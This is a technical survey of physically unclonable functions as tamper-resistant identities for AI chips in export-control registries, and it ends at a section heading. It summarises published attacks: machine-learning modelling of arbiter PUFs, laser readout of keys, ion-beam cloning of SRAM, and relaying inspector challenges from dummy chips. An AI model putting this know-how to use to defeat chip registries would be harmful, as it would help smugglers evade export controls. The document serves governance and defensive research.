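# Physically Unclonable Functions as Chip Identities for AI Compute Governance

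## How manufacturing variation gives a chip an identity

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit, or a way of measuring a circuit, whose output depends on small random differences that arise during chip manufacturing. Two chips with the same design and from the same silicon wafer give different outputs, and not even the manufacturer can choose a particular chip's output. Engineers use PUFs to tell chips apart and to produce secret keys, for instance in anti-counterfeiting tags. Writers on AI governance have proposed using them to give each AI chip (a specialised processor for training and running large AI models) an identity that is hard to forge.

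The demand for chip identities comes mostly from export control. A regulator checking whether a chip is still with its licensed buyer has to recognise that same chip, perhaps years later and perhaps only over a network. A seller who has promised to keep track of its customers has the same problem. The holder may have sold the chip and put something else in its place. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people at Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology sent to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports the accusation that the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists relabelled goods among the methods in five US prosecutions, along with an inspection that involved 2,107 servers, a scale at which labels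 and visual checks prove very little.

### What a forger has to copy

Many chips already carry a fused identifier, a number that the factory writes permanently into one-time-programmable fuses. A common form is the electronic chip ID (ECID), which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. The ECID is unique and survives relabeling, but a forger can read it from the real chip and make another device report it. The forger doesn't have to alter a fuse, because doctored firmware or software between the fuses and the inspector can supply the copied number. Yu and Devadas make the general point in *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items* that a static public number can identify an item, but a verifier who sees the number twice cannot tell the genuine item from the copy.

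A fused secret key closes that gap because it never leaves the chip. *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) describes the standard arrangement, in which the verifier sends a randomly chosen number, the chip signs it with its key, and the verifier checks the signature. A forger now has to extract the key. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) describes two ways to do this: stripping away the package and layers of the chip, or working out the key from fluctuations in the power supply while the chip computes. Fuses store 0 and 1 as clearly different physical states, which makes them dependable but also lets someone who opens the chip read them under a microscope. Once extracted, the key lets any number of devices impersonate that chip.

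With a PUF, the secret comes from the silicon itself. In 2002, Gassend and colleagues considered two ways a forger might copy one. The forger could have chips made from the same masks, but would have to fabricate a huge number and measure each precisely in the hope of finding a match. The forger could instead simulate the chip, but the researchers estimated that this would require knowing the delay of every wire and device on it to within 0.01%, and opening the chip to measure those delays tends to change them. Later attackers found easier methods, which the next section describes.

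A fused key and a PUF are less distinct than the name "PUF" suggests. In *Controlled Physical Random Functions and Applications*, Gassend, van Dijk and colleagues point out that a secret key in a tamper-proof package, with logic that computes a reply from the key and the question, satisfies their definition of a PUF. They call this a "digital PUF" and find it uncompelling because its security depends entirely on keeping a stored number secret.

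*Physically Unclonable Functions* (Maes, 2012) distinguishes assigned identities, which someone writes into an object, from inherent ones, which someone reads out of it. A PUF provides an inherent identity, but it needs an enrolment, a first measurement that the manufacturer records for later comparison or uses to fix a key. Reading is quicker and less intrusive than writing, and it requires no permanent memory for the identity, though the saving hardly matters on an expensive AI chip that has fuses anyway. The drawbacks of an inherent identity are that nobody can make it encode information, such as a wafer position, and that it comes out slightly different every time.

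### Three circuits that produce bits

The idea began with weapons inspection. *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder* (Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar) recounts that during the Cold War a researcher named Bauder proposed spraying nuclear missiles with a thin layer of light-scattering particles. An inspector would light the layer from several angles, record the interference patterns, and compare them with new ones on the next visit. In 2001 Ravikanth Pappu built a similar "physical one-way function", a small block of epoxy full of glass spheres that turned a laser beam into a speckle pattern. The position and polarisation of the beam were the challenge, or input, and the pattern was the response. But an epoxy block is easy to detach from the object it identifies. In 2002 Gassend, Clarke and colleagues used ordinary silicon instead, relying on differences in how fast signals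 travel through identically designed circuits.

Of the silicon designs that followed, the SRAM PUF is the simplest to describe. SRAM is the fast memory found on nearly every processor. Each cell has two halves that feed back on each other, so that it rests in one of two states, 0 or 1. At power-up, before anything is written to the cell, the halves are nearly balanced. But their transistors never match exactly, so one feedback loop is slightly stronger and drives the cell into one state, usually the same one each time. A program that reads a block of memory before anything writes to it therefore gets a string of bits specific to that chip. In some cells the mismatch is so slight that thermal noise determines the state at each power-up. Herder, Yu and colleagues, in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, cite a custom array in which about 4% of cells behaved this way.

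A ring-oscillator PUF generates bits by comparing the speeds of identically drawn circuits. Each circuit is a loop of inverters in which a signal circulates, flipping on every pass, at a frequency set by the delay of the gates. The chip counts the cycles of two loops over the same interval and outputs 1 if the first ran faster, or 0 if the second did. Heat slows both loops, so the comparison mostly cancels out its effect. A set of 256 oscillators has 32,640 pairs to compare, but the comparisons yield at most log₂(256!), or about 1,684, bits of information because they reveal only how the oscillators rank by speed. If A is faster than B and B is faster than C, for example, comparing A with C adds nothing.

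An arbiter PUF splits an electrical pulse into two signals that race along nominally equal paths through, say, 64 stages. One bit of the challenge controls each stage, and the signals go straight through if the bit is 0 or swap paths if it is 1. A latch at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. Each of the 2⁶⁴ possible challenges selects a different pair of routes through the same parts.

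PUFs are classed as weak or strong by how many challenges they can answer. A weak PUF has only one or a few responses; for SRAM, the only challenge is switching it on. Anyone who learns the response can imitate the chip, so it must stay inside the chip, which uses it to derive a key. A strong PUF has so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses, and a verifier can query it from outside. Before the chip ships, the verifier collects a secret table of challenges and responses. Later it sends one of the challenges, accepts a response that is close enough to the recorded one, and discards the entry so that an eavesdropper cannot reuse it.

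Weak PUFs are the more natural candidate for AI chips. A strong PUF is appealing because it needs no cryptographic circuitry, which matters for a tag costing pennies, but an AI chip has room for that circuitry. With a strong PUF, a regulator would also have to guard a secret table of challenges and responses for every chip and refill it as entries ran out. An arbiter PUF's challenges are also far less independent than their number implies, since two challenges that differ only in the last bit send the signals through the first 63 stages in the same way.

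### How far apart two chips are

Whether a PUF works as an identity depends on its uniqueness and reliability, both measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. Uniqueness is the distance between different chips' responses to the same challenge, ideally 50% of the bits, as with two series of coin tosses. Reliability is based on the distance between one chip's repeated responses to the same challenge, ideally zero.

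Maes measured both on 192 test chips made in a 65-nanometre process, reading every response bit 20 times under each condition. The last column below gives the cautious figure that Maes fitted to the worst results across temperatures from about −40 °C to 85 °C and supply voltages from 1.02 to 1.32 V. The latch PUF, another circuit that settles into one of two states at power-up, is an example of a poor result.

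| PUF circuit | Different chips | Same chip at 25 °C | Same chip, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 49.6% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Ring oscillator (paired comparison) | 49.6% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Arbiter | 47.1% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Latch (two arrays without apparent faults) | 35–37% | 2.6–2.8% | 26.3% |

Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues, in *PUFs*, tested 96 chips and also found error rates below 10% for the SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter circuits in every condition they tried. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because their chips had the same numbers of the same circuits, made in the same process, and were probably the same design. AI chips use much finer processes, for which the best evidence is Hunt-Schroeder's 2025 dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*. It reports measurements on 12-, 5- and 3-nanometre test chips, with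 error rates as low as zero when the circuit used only bits that an earlier test had found stable.

Suppose, for example, that each chip yields 256 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the verifier declares a match when at most 64 bits differ from the enrolled response. Two different chips will disagree on about 128 bits. The chance that they disagree on 64 or fewer is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(256, i) for i from 0 to 64, divided by 2²⁵⁶. Ten million chips form some 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.01. A forger trying to match one particular chip by making others at random would need around 4 × 10¹⁵ of them.

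If each bit of a genuine chip has a 10% chance of flipping, which is worse than the SRAM or ring-oscillator figures above, the chip's response will differ from its enrolled response in about 26 bits. The chance that more than 64 bits differ is between one and two in a trillion, so the verifier almost never rejects the right chip.

The false-match probability depends heavily on both assumptions about the bits. If each bit is 1 with probability 70% on every chip, two chips disagree on 42% of their bits instead of half. The chance of a false match then rises to about 10⁻⁸, and the ten million chips contain roughly half a million false matches. Correlation between bits has a similar effect. If the bits came in identical pairs, the 256 bits would amount to 128 independent ones, and the false-match probability would be about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹.

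Real circuits fall between these cases and the ideal. Herder and colleagues describe a study of off-the-shelf memory in which cells were so biased towards 1 that 512 bytes, or 4,096 bits, held only about 200 bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard the response is to guess on the first try. Katzenbeisser and colleagues ran a compression program over their data, because predictable bits compress. The SRAM responses did not shrink, while the ring-oscillator responses shrank to 77% of their length and the arbiter responses to about half.

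A designer can make up for some of the loss by using longer responses. Using the cautious figures, Maes calculated how long a response must be to reduce the rates of false matches and false refusals to about one in 10¹² each. The SRAM circuit needs 196 bits, counting 47 or fewer differences as a match, while the latch circuit needs 20,464 bits.

### From a noisy measurement to a signature

An approximate match is enough to recognise a chip, but a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. A weak PUF therefore needs a way to turn its varying response into a stable key. The usual method relies on an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ from each other in so many bits that a codeword with a few errors is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

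At enrolment the chip measures its response, w, and picks a random codeword, c, of the same length. It then computes the helper data, h = w XOR c, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The chip or its owner stores h, which need not be secret, and the chip discards w and c.

When the chip next needs its key, it measures again and gets w′, which differs from w in a few places. It computes w′ XOR h. Because h contains w, the two measurements cancel except where they disagree, leaving c with errors in exactly those positions. The decoder removes the errors and returns c. The chip then computes c XOR h to recover w and passes w through a hash function to produce a fixed-length key.

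A toy example with five bits and only two codewords, 00000 and 11111, shows each step. Suppose the enrolled response w is 10110 and the codeword c is 11111, so h = w XOR c = 01001. Later the third bit flips and the chip reads 10010. XORing this reading with h gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the decoder returns 11111, and XORing that with h recovers the enrolled response, 10110.

The helper data is public, and it leaks information about the response. Anyone who sees 01001 knows that w is either 10110 or 01001, so the five response bits provide only one secret bit. Bias reduces the secrecy further. If the cells come up 1 in 70% of cases, 10110 is more likely because it has more 1s, and an attacker who guesses it will be right 70% of the time. This is one reason to hash a long response down to a much shorter key.

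Practical codes are more efficient, but they still give up secret bits to correct errors. Herder and colleagues describe a code that corrects up to 30 errors in 255 bits but exposes 192 bits of information, leaving at most 63 secret. At a 10% error rate, a block of 255 bits contains more than 30 errors about one time in seven, so even this code is too weak for a very noisy circuit. Better schemes also record how reliable each bit is and give less weight to the less reliable ones. Herder and colleagues describe one that produces a 128-bit key from 1,536 SRAM bits with an average error rate of 15%, failing no more than about once in a million attempts.

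Once the key exists, ordinary cryptography can verify the chip's identity. In a design that Rührmair and colleagues describe, the PUF output serves as the seed for a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer publishes the public key, and a certification authority certifies it. To check the chip years later, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip measures its PUF, applies the helper data, rebuilds the private key and signs the number. The verifier then tests the signature against the public key on record. A forger can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange because the next number will be different. The verifier also holds no secret that a thief could steal, whereas it would if it shared a symmetric key with the chip.

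A fused private key would produce the same kind of signature, and the verifier could not tell which kind of key the chip used. The PUF changes what a thief finds inside the chip. While the power is off, there is no key to read, only helper data and unmeasured silicon. Once the chip is powered on, the key exists as ordinary digital data for at least a moment, which Rührmair and colleagues call a single digital point of failure. Anyone who captures the key at that moment can sign as the chip from any other machine, without cloning the silicon.

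## How physically unclonable functions have been attacked, and what has held

The term "physically unclonable function" implies that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same responses, predict the responses without the chip, or read out the key the chip derives from them. A registry of AI chips would depend mostly on the key staying secret, because a weak PUF's responses never leave the chip. The most thorough attacks have targeted unpredictability, and they rule out most strong PUFs.

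### Predicting the responses

Let D be the gap between the two racing signals in an arbiter PUF, the upper signal's delay minus the lower one's. Every stage adds a small fixed amount to D, and a stage that swaps the signals also reverses the sign of the gap built up so far. If bᵢ is the challenge bit at stage i, let sᵢ = 1 − 2bᵢ, which is +1 when the signals go straight and −1 when they cross. Then

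Dᵢ = sᵢDᵢ₋₁ + sᵢαᵢ + βᵢ

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are constants of the stage: half the difference and half the sum of the amounts it adds in its straight and crossed settings. Applying the rule through all k stages turns the final gap into a weighted sum:

D = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ + wₖ₊₁

Each φᵢ is the product of sᵢ through sₖ, and φ has a constant 1 added as its last entry. The circuit's response to a challenge c is then sign(w·φ(c)).

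Anyone who sees the challenge can calculate φ. All the manufacturing variation is in w, which has 65 numbers for a 64-stage PUF. Each observed response shows which side of a flat boundary, set by w, the point φ lies on. With a few hundred responses, an attacker can locate the boundary accurately enough to predict most of the 2⁶⁴ responses.

In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues measured how quickly this works. They simulated PUFs with the delay model and fitted the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They also attacked XOR arbiter PUFs, in which several arbiter circuits receive the same challenge and the chip outputs only the XOR of their answers. The times below are for one core of a PC worth less than €1,000.

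| Simulated PUF, 64 stages | Pairs observed | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR of 4 arbiters | 12,000 | 99% | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| XOR of 5 arbiters | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| XOR of 6 arbiters | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |

The attacker only needs to eavesdrop or hold the chip briefly. Most electrical strong PUFs run at a few megahertz, so even at a million responses a second, collecting the 18,050 challenge-response pairs takes about 18 milliseconds.

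A model that predicts 95% of a chip's responses correctly can pass as the chip. A real 64-stage arbiter PUF changes 4.57% of its responses when the temperature shifts by 45 °C, and a verifier who tolerates that many errors from the genuine circuit must also tolerate them from a model. Noise in the attacker's training data gives the defender little protection. When Rührmair and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training responses of a 128-stage XOR of four arbiters, models trained on 200,000 challenge-response pairs still reached about 94% accuracy on average. Yu and Devadas report that later attacks also succeeded on real silicon.

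The table suggests XORing more circuits together as a defence, but the circuits' errors accumulate. If each circuit independently flips 5% of its responses, an XOR of six agrees with its own enrolled response about 77% of the time, and an XOR of twenty about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Even a quieter circuit would not be safe, because its noise leaks information. If a response flips when the attacker repeats a challenge, at least one of the hidden races was nearly a tie. The attacker can use this to learn the circuits one at a time instead of modeling their XORed output. Yu and Devadas describe a 2015 attack that used this method to learn XOR PUFs with more than 20 circuits from a few hundred thousand response bits.

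One set of countermeasures restricts what the attacker can collect. The chip adds random bits to each challenge, so nobody can repeat a challenge, and it releases new responses only after the server has proved its identity. The server keeps a secret model of each chip instead of a secret table of responses.

Designers have kept proposing new circuits. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, list the interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and the heterogeneous feed-forward PUF, proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. They describe the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several internal circuits depending on the challenge, as currently "secure", and the quotation marks are theirs. They object that designers test new circuits against attacks built for older ones, so a new circuit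 may seem strong only because nobody has yet written the right attack. They propose calculating the attacker's advantage from the probability of each unseen response, without training a model.

The same doubt applies to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025), which proposes a strong PUF made from memory cells that store data as electrical resistance. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) adds that prediction accuracy alone is a misleading measure, because an attacker may need far more observed challenge-response pairs to reach the same accuracy on one PUF than on another. Neural networks have reduced the number of pairs needed for several arbiter designs that were thought to be harder to predict.

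None of these modeling attacks works on an SRAM PUF used only to derive a key, because the attacker never sees the responses needed to fit a model.

### Making a physical twin

In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and others at the Technische Universität Berlin made the first successful clone by measuring how a target chip's SRAM started up and then editing a second chip's SRAM to match. *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) summarises the method. Working from the back of the chip, the researchers trimmed or disconnected individual transistors with a focused ion beam, which can cut structures too small to see. Each altered cell lost its near-perfect balance and powered up in the state they wanted, while the memory still worked normally.

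The cloning required physical possession of the target and a failure-analysis laboratory. The researchers imposed the pattern cell by cell after manufacture, so their work didn't refute the claim that a factory cannot choose a chip's responses, but it made that claim less reassuring. In the survey that recounts the missile tags, Rührmair and colleagues point out that a forgery can be a device that computes the right answer, even if its insides don't resemble the original's. For a weak PUF, this is easier than physical cloning, because someone who has read the SRAM pattern closely enough to clone it can calculate the key from that pattern and the public helper data.

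### Reading the key out of a running chip

The same Berlin group showed that reading a PUF's start-up values with a laser could take little work. The laser warms a transistor slightly, the heat produces a small voltage, and the resulting change in current depends on whether the memory cell holds 0 or 1. Nedospasov and colleagues read about 500 bytes of start-up values in one scan of a microcontroller with features of roughly 600 nanometres, and about 900 bytes from another with features of roughly 300. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, shows a similar readout at 180 nanometres. The chips were commercial products, but the PUFs were proofs of concept that the researchers set up in ordinary memory.

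In *No Place to Hide*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues extracted the key itself from a commercial 60-nanometre FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can configure). They built a small ring-oscillator PUF and a key-unwrapping circuit with 8-bit keys, and read every key bit from the pattern of laser light that the registers reflected. They could also measure an individual oscillator's frequency without touching it, which is enough to work out the PUF's responses. The attack needs a laser microscope, control of the running chip and a rough idea of where the registers are. The researchers had placed the registers themselves in this test, and finding them on a real product could be the hardest part.

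These results undermine a common argument for PUFs, that opening the chip changes the silicon and so destroys the secret. Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without affecting the SRAM response. Lohrke and colleagues observe that error correction for noise will also repair a few bits damaged by tampering. A vendor who designs the key to survive heat, voltage changes and ageing therefore also reduces the sensitivity that would reveal tampering. Lohrke and colleagues found experimental proof of tamper evidence only for optical PUFs and for PUFs built into a protective coating.

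It is uncertain how well the laser attacks would work on AI chips. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) puts the resolution of the best optical probes at about 200 nanometres. It cites a key extraction from a 28-nanometre FPGA and a readout of 14-nanometre SRAM, but predicts that densely packed logic on the newest processes will be much harder to read. AI chips are denser still, although registers spread over a larger area are easier to tell apart than single transistors. Later researchers also reduced the need to know a chip's layout. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes using deep learning to extract a key from a microcontroller's SRAM without reverse-engineering the chip.

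Other attacks avoid opening the chip. SRAM briefly keeps traces of its old contents after the power goes off, and Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) used this to clone two SRAM PUF implementations in purpose-built 65-nanometre chips. Their result is the most worrying for a weak PUF because the attack was non-invasive and the manufacturing process was less outdated.

Attackers can also target the error-correction step. Helper data always leaks some information, and *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) warns that the code's redundancy can also help an intruder. Someone who destroys part of a PUF while measuring it may be able to fill in the missing bits, as the chip's own decoder would. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* describes a weakness in designs that let outsiders choose which SRAM cells go into a hash. By comparing hashes of slightly different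 selections, an attacker can map the whole response unless the chip mixes in a fresh random number each time.

Once the key is in use, a PUF gives it no special protection. Bellemare (2024) notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that neither Intel's SGX nor Sanctum, an academic secure processor that can derive its root key from a PUF, protects its signing key from an attacker who measures power consumption during a signature. An attacker who can run unauthorised firmware may not need the key, because firmware with permission to request signatures could give false answers under a genuine identity. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes using a laser to make a commercial security chip run such firmware, although the chip's secret storage withstood further attack.

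A careless configuration can let an attacker skip all this laboratory work. *DUFT* (2026) presents an SRAM PUF authentication design that uses 96 kilobytes of a commercial microcontroller's memory. It describes the board as a proof of concept because a production device would need its debug port disabled and its memory protected from readout.

### Heat, voltage and age

A PUF can also fail without an attacker, by giving its rightful owner the wrong key. Small changes in supply voltage matter for unprotected circuits. In the 64-stage arbiter PUF that Rührmair and colleagues cite, a 2% voltage change in either direction changed 2.16% of the responses. A feed-forward version, in which early races set some of the later switches, kept only about 90% of its responses stable. Rührmair and colleagues' software model of a similar circuit reached 99%, making it more consistent than the physical PUF.

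Choosing circuits carefully can make responses much more reliable. In *Improving the Reliability of FPGA CRO PUFs*, Cook, Tripp and colleagues chose the wiring of each pair of ring oscillators to make their speeds as different as possible. They tested 4,074-bit responses on six commercial FPGA boards, at 0.8 to 1.2 volts and 25 to 65 °C, and report an error rate below one in a million per bit. They suggest that some applications could do without error correction. At an error rate of one in a million, an uncorrected 256-bit key would still be wrong about once in 4,000 attempts, which would be a nuisance across a large fleet of chips.

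Ageing is harder to judge, because it takes years and depends on use. An SRAM cell that holds one value for a long time wears unevenly, which can push it towards the opposite value at the next power-up. Synopsys' *SRAM PUF* reports accelerated ageing tests and a patented technique that the company says can guarantee reliability over a chip's lifetime. Hunt-Schroeder instead used accelerated ageing to strengthen cells' existing bias towards one state, which removes the need to store a list of stable cells.

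An oxide-breakdown PUF applies a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one of each pair fails, which permanently records a bit. This makes the PUF stable but gives up a PUF's main advantage, because the damage can be read with the power off, much like a fuse. Bellemare cites an attack that identified the broken transistors under an electron microscope and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

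### Countermeasures and the cost per chip

Defenders mainly reply that an SRAM or ring-oscillator PUF stores no key, so the attacker has to work on a live chip. Synopsys says that security laboratories attacked its SRAM PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes without success. Synopsys is describing its own product, but that product includes countermeasures that the proof-of-concept PUFs lacked. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) instead concludes that SRAM PUFs only "marginally improve security" over conventional key storage. Its evidence is older and shows how an SRAM PUF fares with few protections around it.

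A designer can add several protections, each at a price:

- Shuffling the key registers and randomising their reset values makes laser images harder to interpret. It takes extra logic, and it only hides the key.
- Masking splits the key into random shares, so that power measurements reveal less, and redundancy repeats calculations to catch induced faults. Bellemare notes that both slow the chip down.
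- Oscillators spread across the chip can detect the slight heating from a laser. Ordinary silicon light sensors probably cannot, because Lohrke and colleagues used a wavelength that silicon barely absorbs.
- A self-destruct circuit, which Hunt-Schroeder demonstrated in silicon, physically ruins the PUF when it detects tampering. A false alarm would then permanently erase the identity of an expensive chip.

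Alarms also have to react quickly. CASA's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* describes an attack that lowers the supply voltage so abruptly that sensors often fail to react, and secrets stay in the chip, where a laser can read them. The attack worked against FPGA versions of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, including its alert system.

Published estimates of the time and money an attack takes are easier to find for fused keys than for PUFs. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), on a commercial microcontroller that stores secrets in antifuses, estimates one to two weeks of preparation and then one to two days per chip. At that rate, a thousand chips would take 1,000 to 2,000 days on one machine. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* puts the cost of its laser laboratory at around $250,000. The target in that attack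 was a payment-style card without a known PUF.

Such costs are enough to deter attacks on a cheap tag, but they are a weaker deterrent for AI chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. If a $250,000 laboratory processed one chip every one to two days for a year, the equipment would cost roughly $700 to $1,400 per chip, before wages and failures. This estimate combines two different attacks on much simpler chips, so the real figure could be far higher. A smuggler also needs the chip to work afterwards in order to sell it. This hinders any method that cuts into the silicon, but is less of an obstacle to power measurements or a laser aimed at the back of an intact chip.

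| PUF type | Best known attack | Access needed | What remains sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Model learned from hundreds to thousands of pairs | Eavesdropping or brief queries | Use inside a chip that hides the raw responses |
| XOR arbiter | Model learned from unstable responses, even with 20 or more circuits | Repeated queries | Protocols that prevent repeats and ration responses |
| Newer strong PUFs | Machine learning, two to four years after publication in two cases | Observed pairs | Configurable tristate PUF, on present evidence |
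| Ring oscillator, deriving a key | Laser measurement on a 60 nm commercial FPGA | Opened, running chip and a laser laboratory | No stored key with the power off; no exposed pairs to model |
| SRAM | Laser readout at 180–600 nm; non-invasive cloning at 65 nm | Control of the chip's power; a laboratory for laser readout | No stored key with the power off; no exposed pairs to model |
| Oxide breakdown | Electron-microscope imaging | Opened chip, power off | Stable responses, but no protection at rest from imaging |

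## What a PUF would add to chip registries and attestation

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are meant to be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes an international version. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, which auditors could search for diverted chips. The factory would give each chip a unique physical identifier so that anyone holding the chip could match it to its ledger entry.

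### One chip from factory to scrap

Suppose a factory enrols a chip, the designer sells it to a server maker, a cloud company takes it over, an inspector visits, and years later the chip fails. The table compares what three kinds of identity would prove at each step. The fused key and the PUF each supply a private signing key, and the registry holds the matching public key.

| Step | Fused number | Fused key | PUF-derived key | What none of them proves |
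|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The factory recorded this number | The factory recorded this chip's public key | The same, for a key that began inside the chip | That the factory enrolled every chip |
| Sale | The number on the invoice is genuine | The chip in the box is the enrolled one | The same | Who really controls the buyer |
| Transfer | The number on the paperwork is genuine | The chip changing hands is the enrolled one | The same | That the seller reports every transfer |
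| Inspection | Some device reports the right number | Some device with access to the key has just answered | The same | What the chip is used for, or where it goes next |
| Retirement | Which chip this was, if a laboratory can still read the fuses | The same, but whoever reads the key can sign as the chip | Nothing, once the chip no longer powers up | That a missing chip no longer exists |

While the chip works, the two kinds of key differ mainly in how hard they are to steal.

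A registry could omit some chips from the first day, and PUFs on the registered chips would not reveal the missing ones. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for near-state-of-the-art "ghost chips". A known factory could still under-report its output, and to detect this, they suggest monitoring its equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates checks on declared computing from the search for hidden data centres. Its suggestions for both include whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

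No circuit can measure who legally owns a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. They were genuine, so they would have passed any identity check on the day of the visit. CNAS adds that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but exposing one can take investigators years.

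Keys would be more useful against an operator who sells the real chips and leaves dummies in the racks. The dummies could not sign an inspector's random number, and software could check thousands of chips this way at once. But a dummy with an internet connection could forward the number to the real chip in another country and pass the signature back. To rule this out, the inspector would have to cut the connection or check that the reply came too quickly to have been relayed.

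Retirement is easy to abuse because chips in large clusters fail regularly, so an owner could plausibly record a chip as scrapped when it has been sent abroad. The registry's operators would want to inspect the remains. A plain fused number has an advantage over a PUF for this check, because a PUF cannot identify a chip that no longer works.

### What the proposals ask for

Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, leave open how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. They mention PUFs in a footnote as "one preliminary idea" and note that ordinary end-user checks could cost less.

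*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists hard-to-spoof chip IDs among the unsolved problems. The two candidates it names are PUFs and identifiers that the lithography company Multibeam proposes to write during wafer fabrication. Conventional lithography prints the same mask pattern on every chip, while Multibeam's electron beams can draw a different one on each. The identifier would then be part of the chip's structure, but a forger could still copy it if it is a public number. Reuel and colleagues ask how secure and feasible both candidates are, and how much they would reduce usability and chip performance.

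Other proposals need a secure chip identity, but not necessarily a PUF. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. Their summary calls for a way to track who owns the chips and for inspections to check for tampering, but does not mention PUFs.

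According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the RAND Corporation's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, by Kulp and others, traces the security of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, to keys that the manufacturer fuses into it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to limit cluster size in which each chip checks the cryptographic ID of any chip that connects to it. A fused key or a PUF could supply that ID.

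Ansari rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research, and reports that the security and feasibility of PUFs still need study. A registry can start without PUFs by using the identifiers chips already carry. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and Ansari did not survey chip engineers.

### Committing to the records that already exist

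A cheaper proposal is to use the manufacturer's own records. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, has probably kept the ECIDs, or some equivalent, of the chips it has made. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, infers this from industry practice, without confirmation from TSMC, and asks the company to make the record tamper-evident now.

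TSMC would build a Merkle tree by hashing each chip's record, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until a single value, the root, was left. Changing any record would change the root. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch and keep the records private. To prove later that a chip was on the list, it would reveal that chip's record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For ten million chips, that means 24 hashes, or 768 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. ECIDs follow a regular pattern, so each record should also contain a random value. Otherwise, an outsider could guess neighbouring ECIDs and test the guesses against the revealed hashes.

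The published root would stop an insider from quietly deleting diverted chips from the list. Cankaya takes that threat seriously because Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. The root would not expose chips that TSMC had left off the list from the beginning. Cankaya finds this scenario contrived, since someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That argument works well for chips made in past years, but less well for chips made after a treaty or strict export rule gives someone a motive to hide them.

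Cankaya also argues that ECIDs are hard to alter. An attacker can corrupt the number by blowing extra fuses, but changing it to a chosen value means opening the package and rebuilding circuitry with an ion beam, which may leave traces. A forger can instead build a substitute that reports a copied number.

A PUF would help against that substitute because its key would tie a particular chip to one record in the list, whereas the published root protects only the list itself. The factory could put each chip's public key into its record before hashing, and an inspector would then check both the chip's signature and the record's place under the root. A key stored in fuses would work the same way and is available sooner. An H100 can already sign statements with keys that trace back to its fuses, so Nvidia could commit to a list of the matching public keys without changing the hardware. A PUF would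 improve on this only by protecting against someone who opens chips to steal keys.

### Who has to be trusted at enrolment

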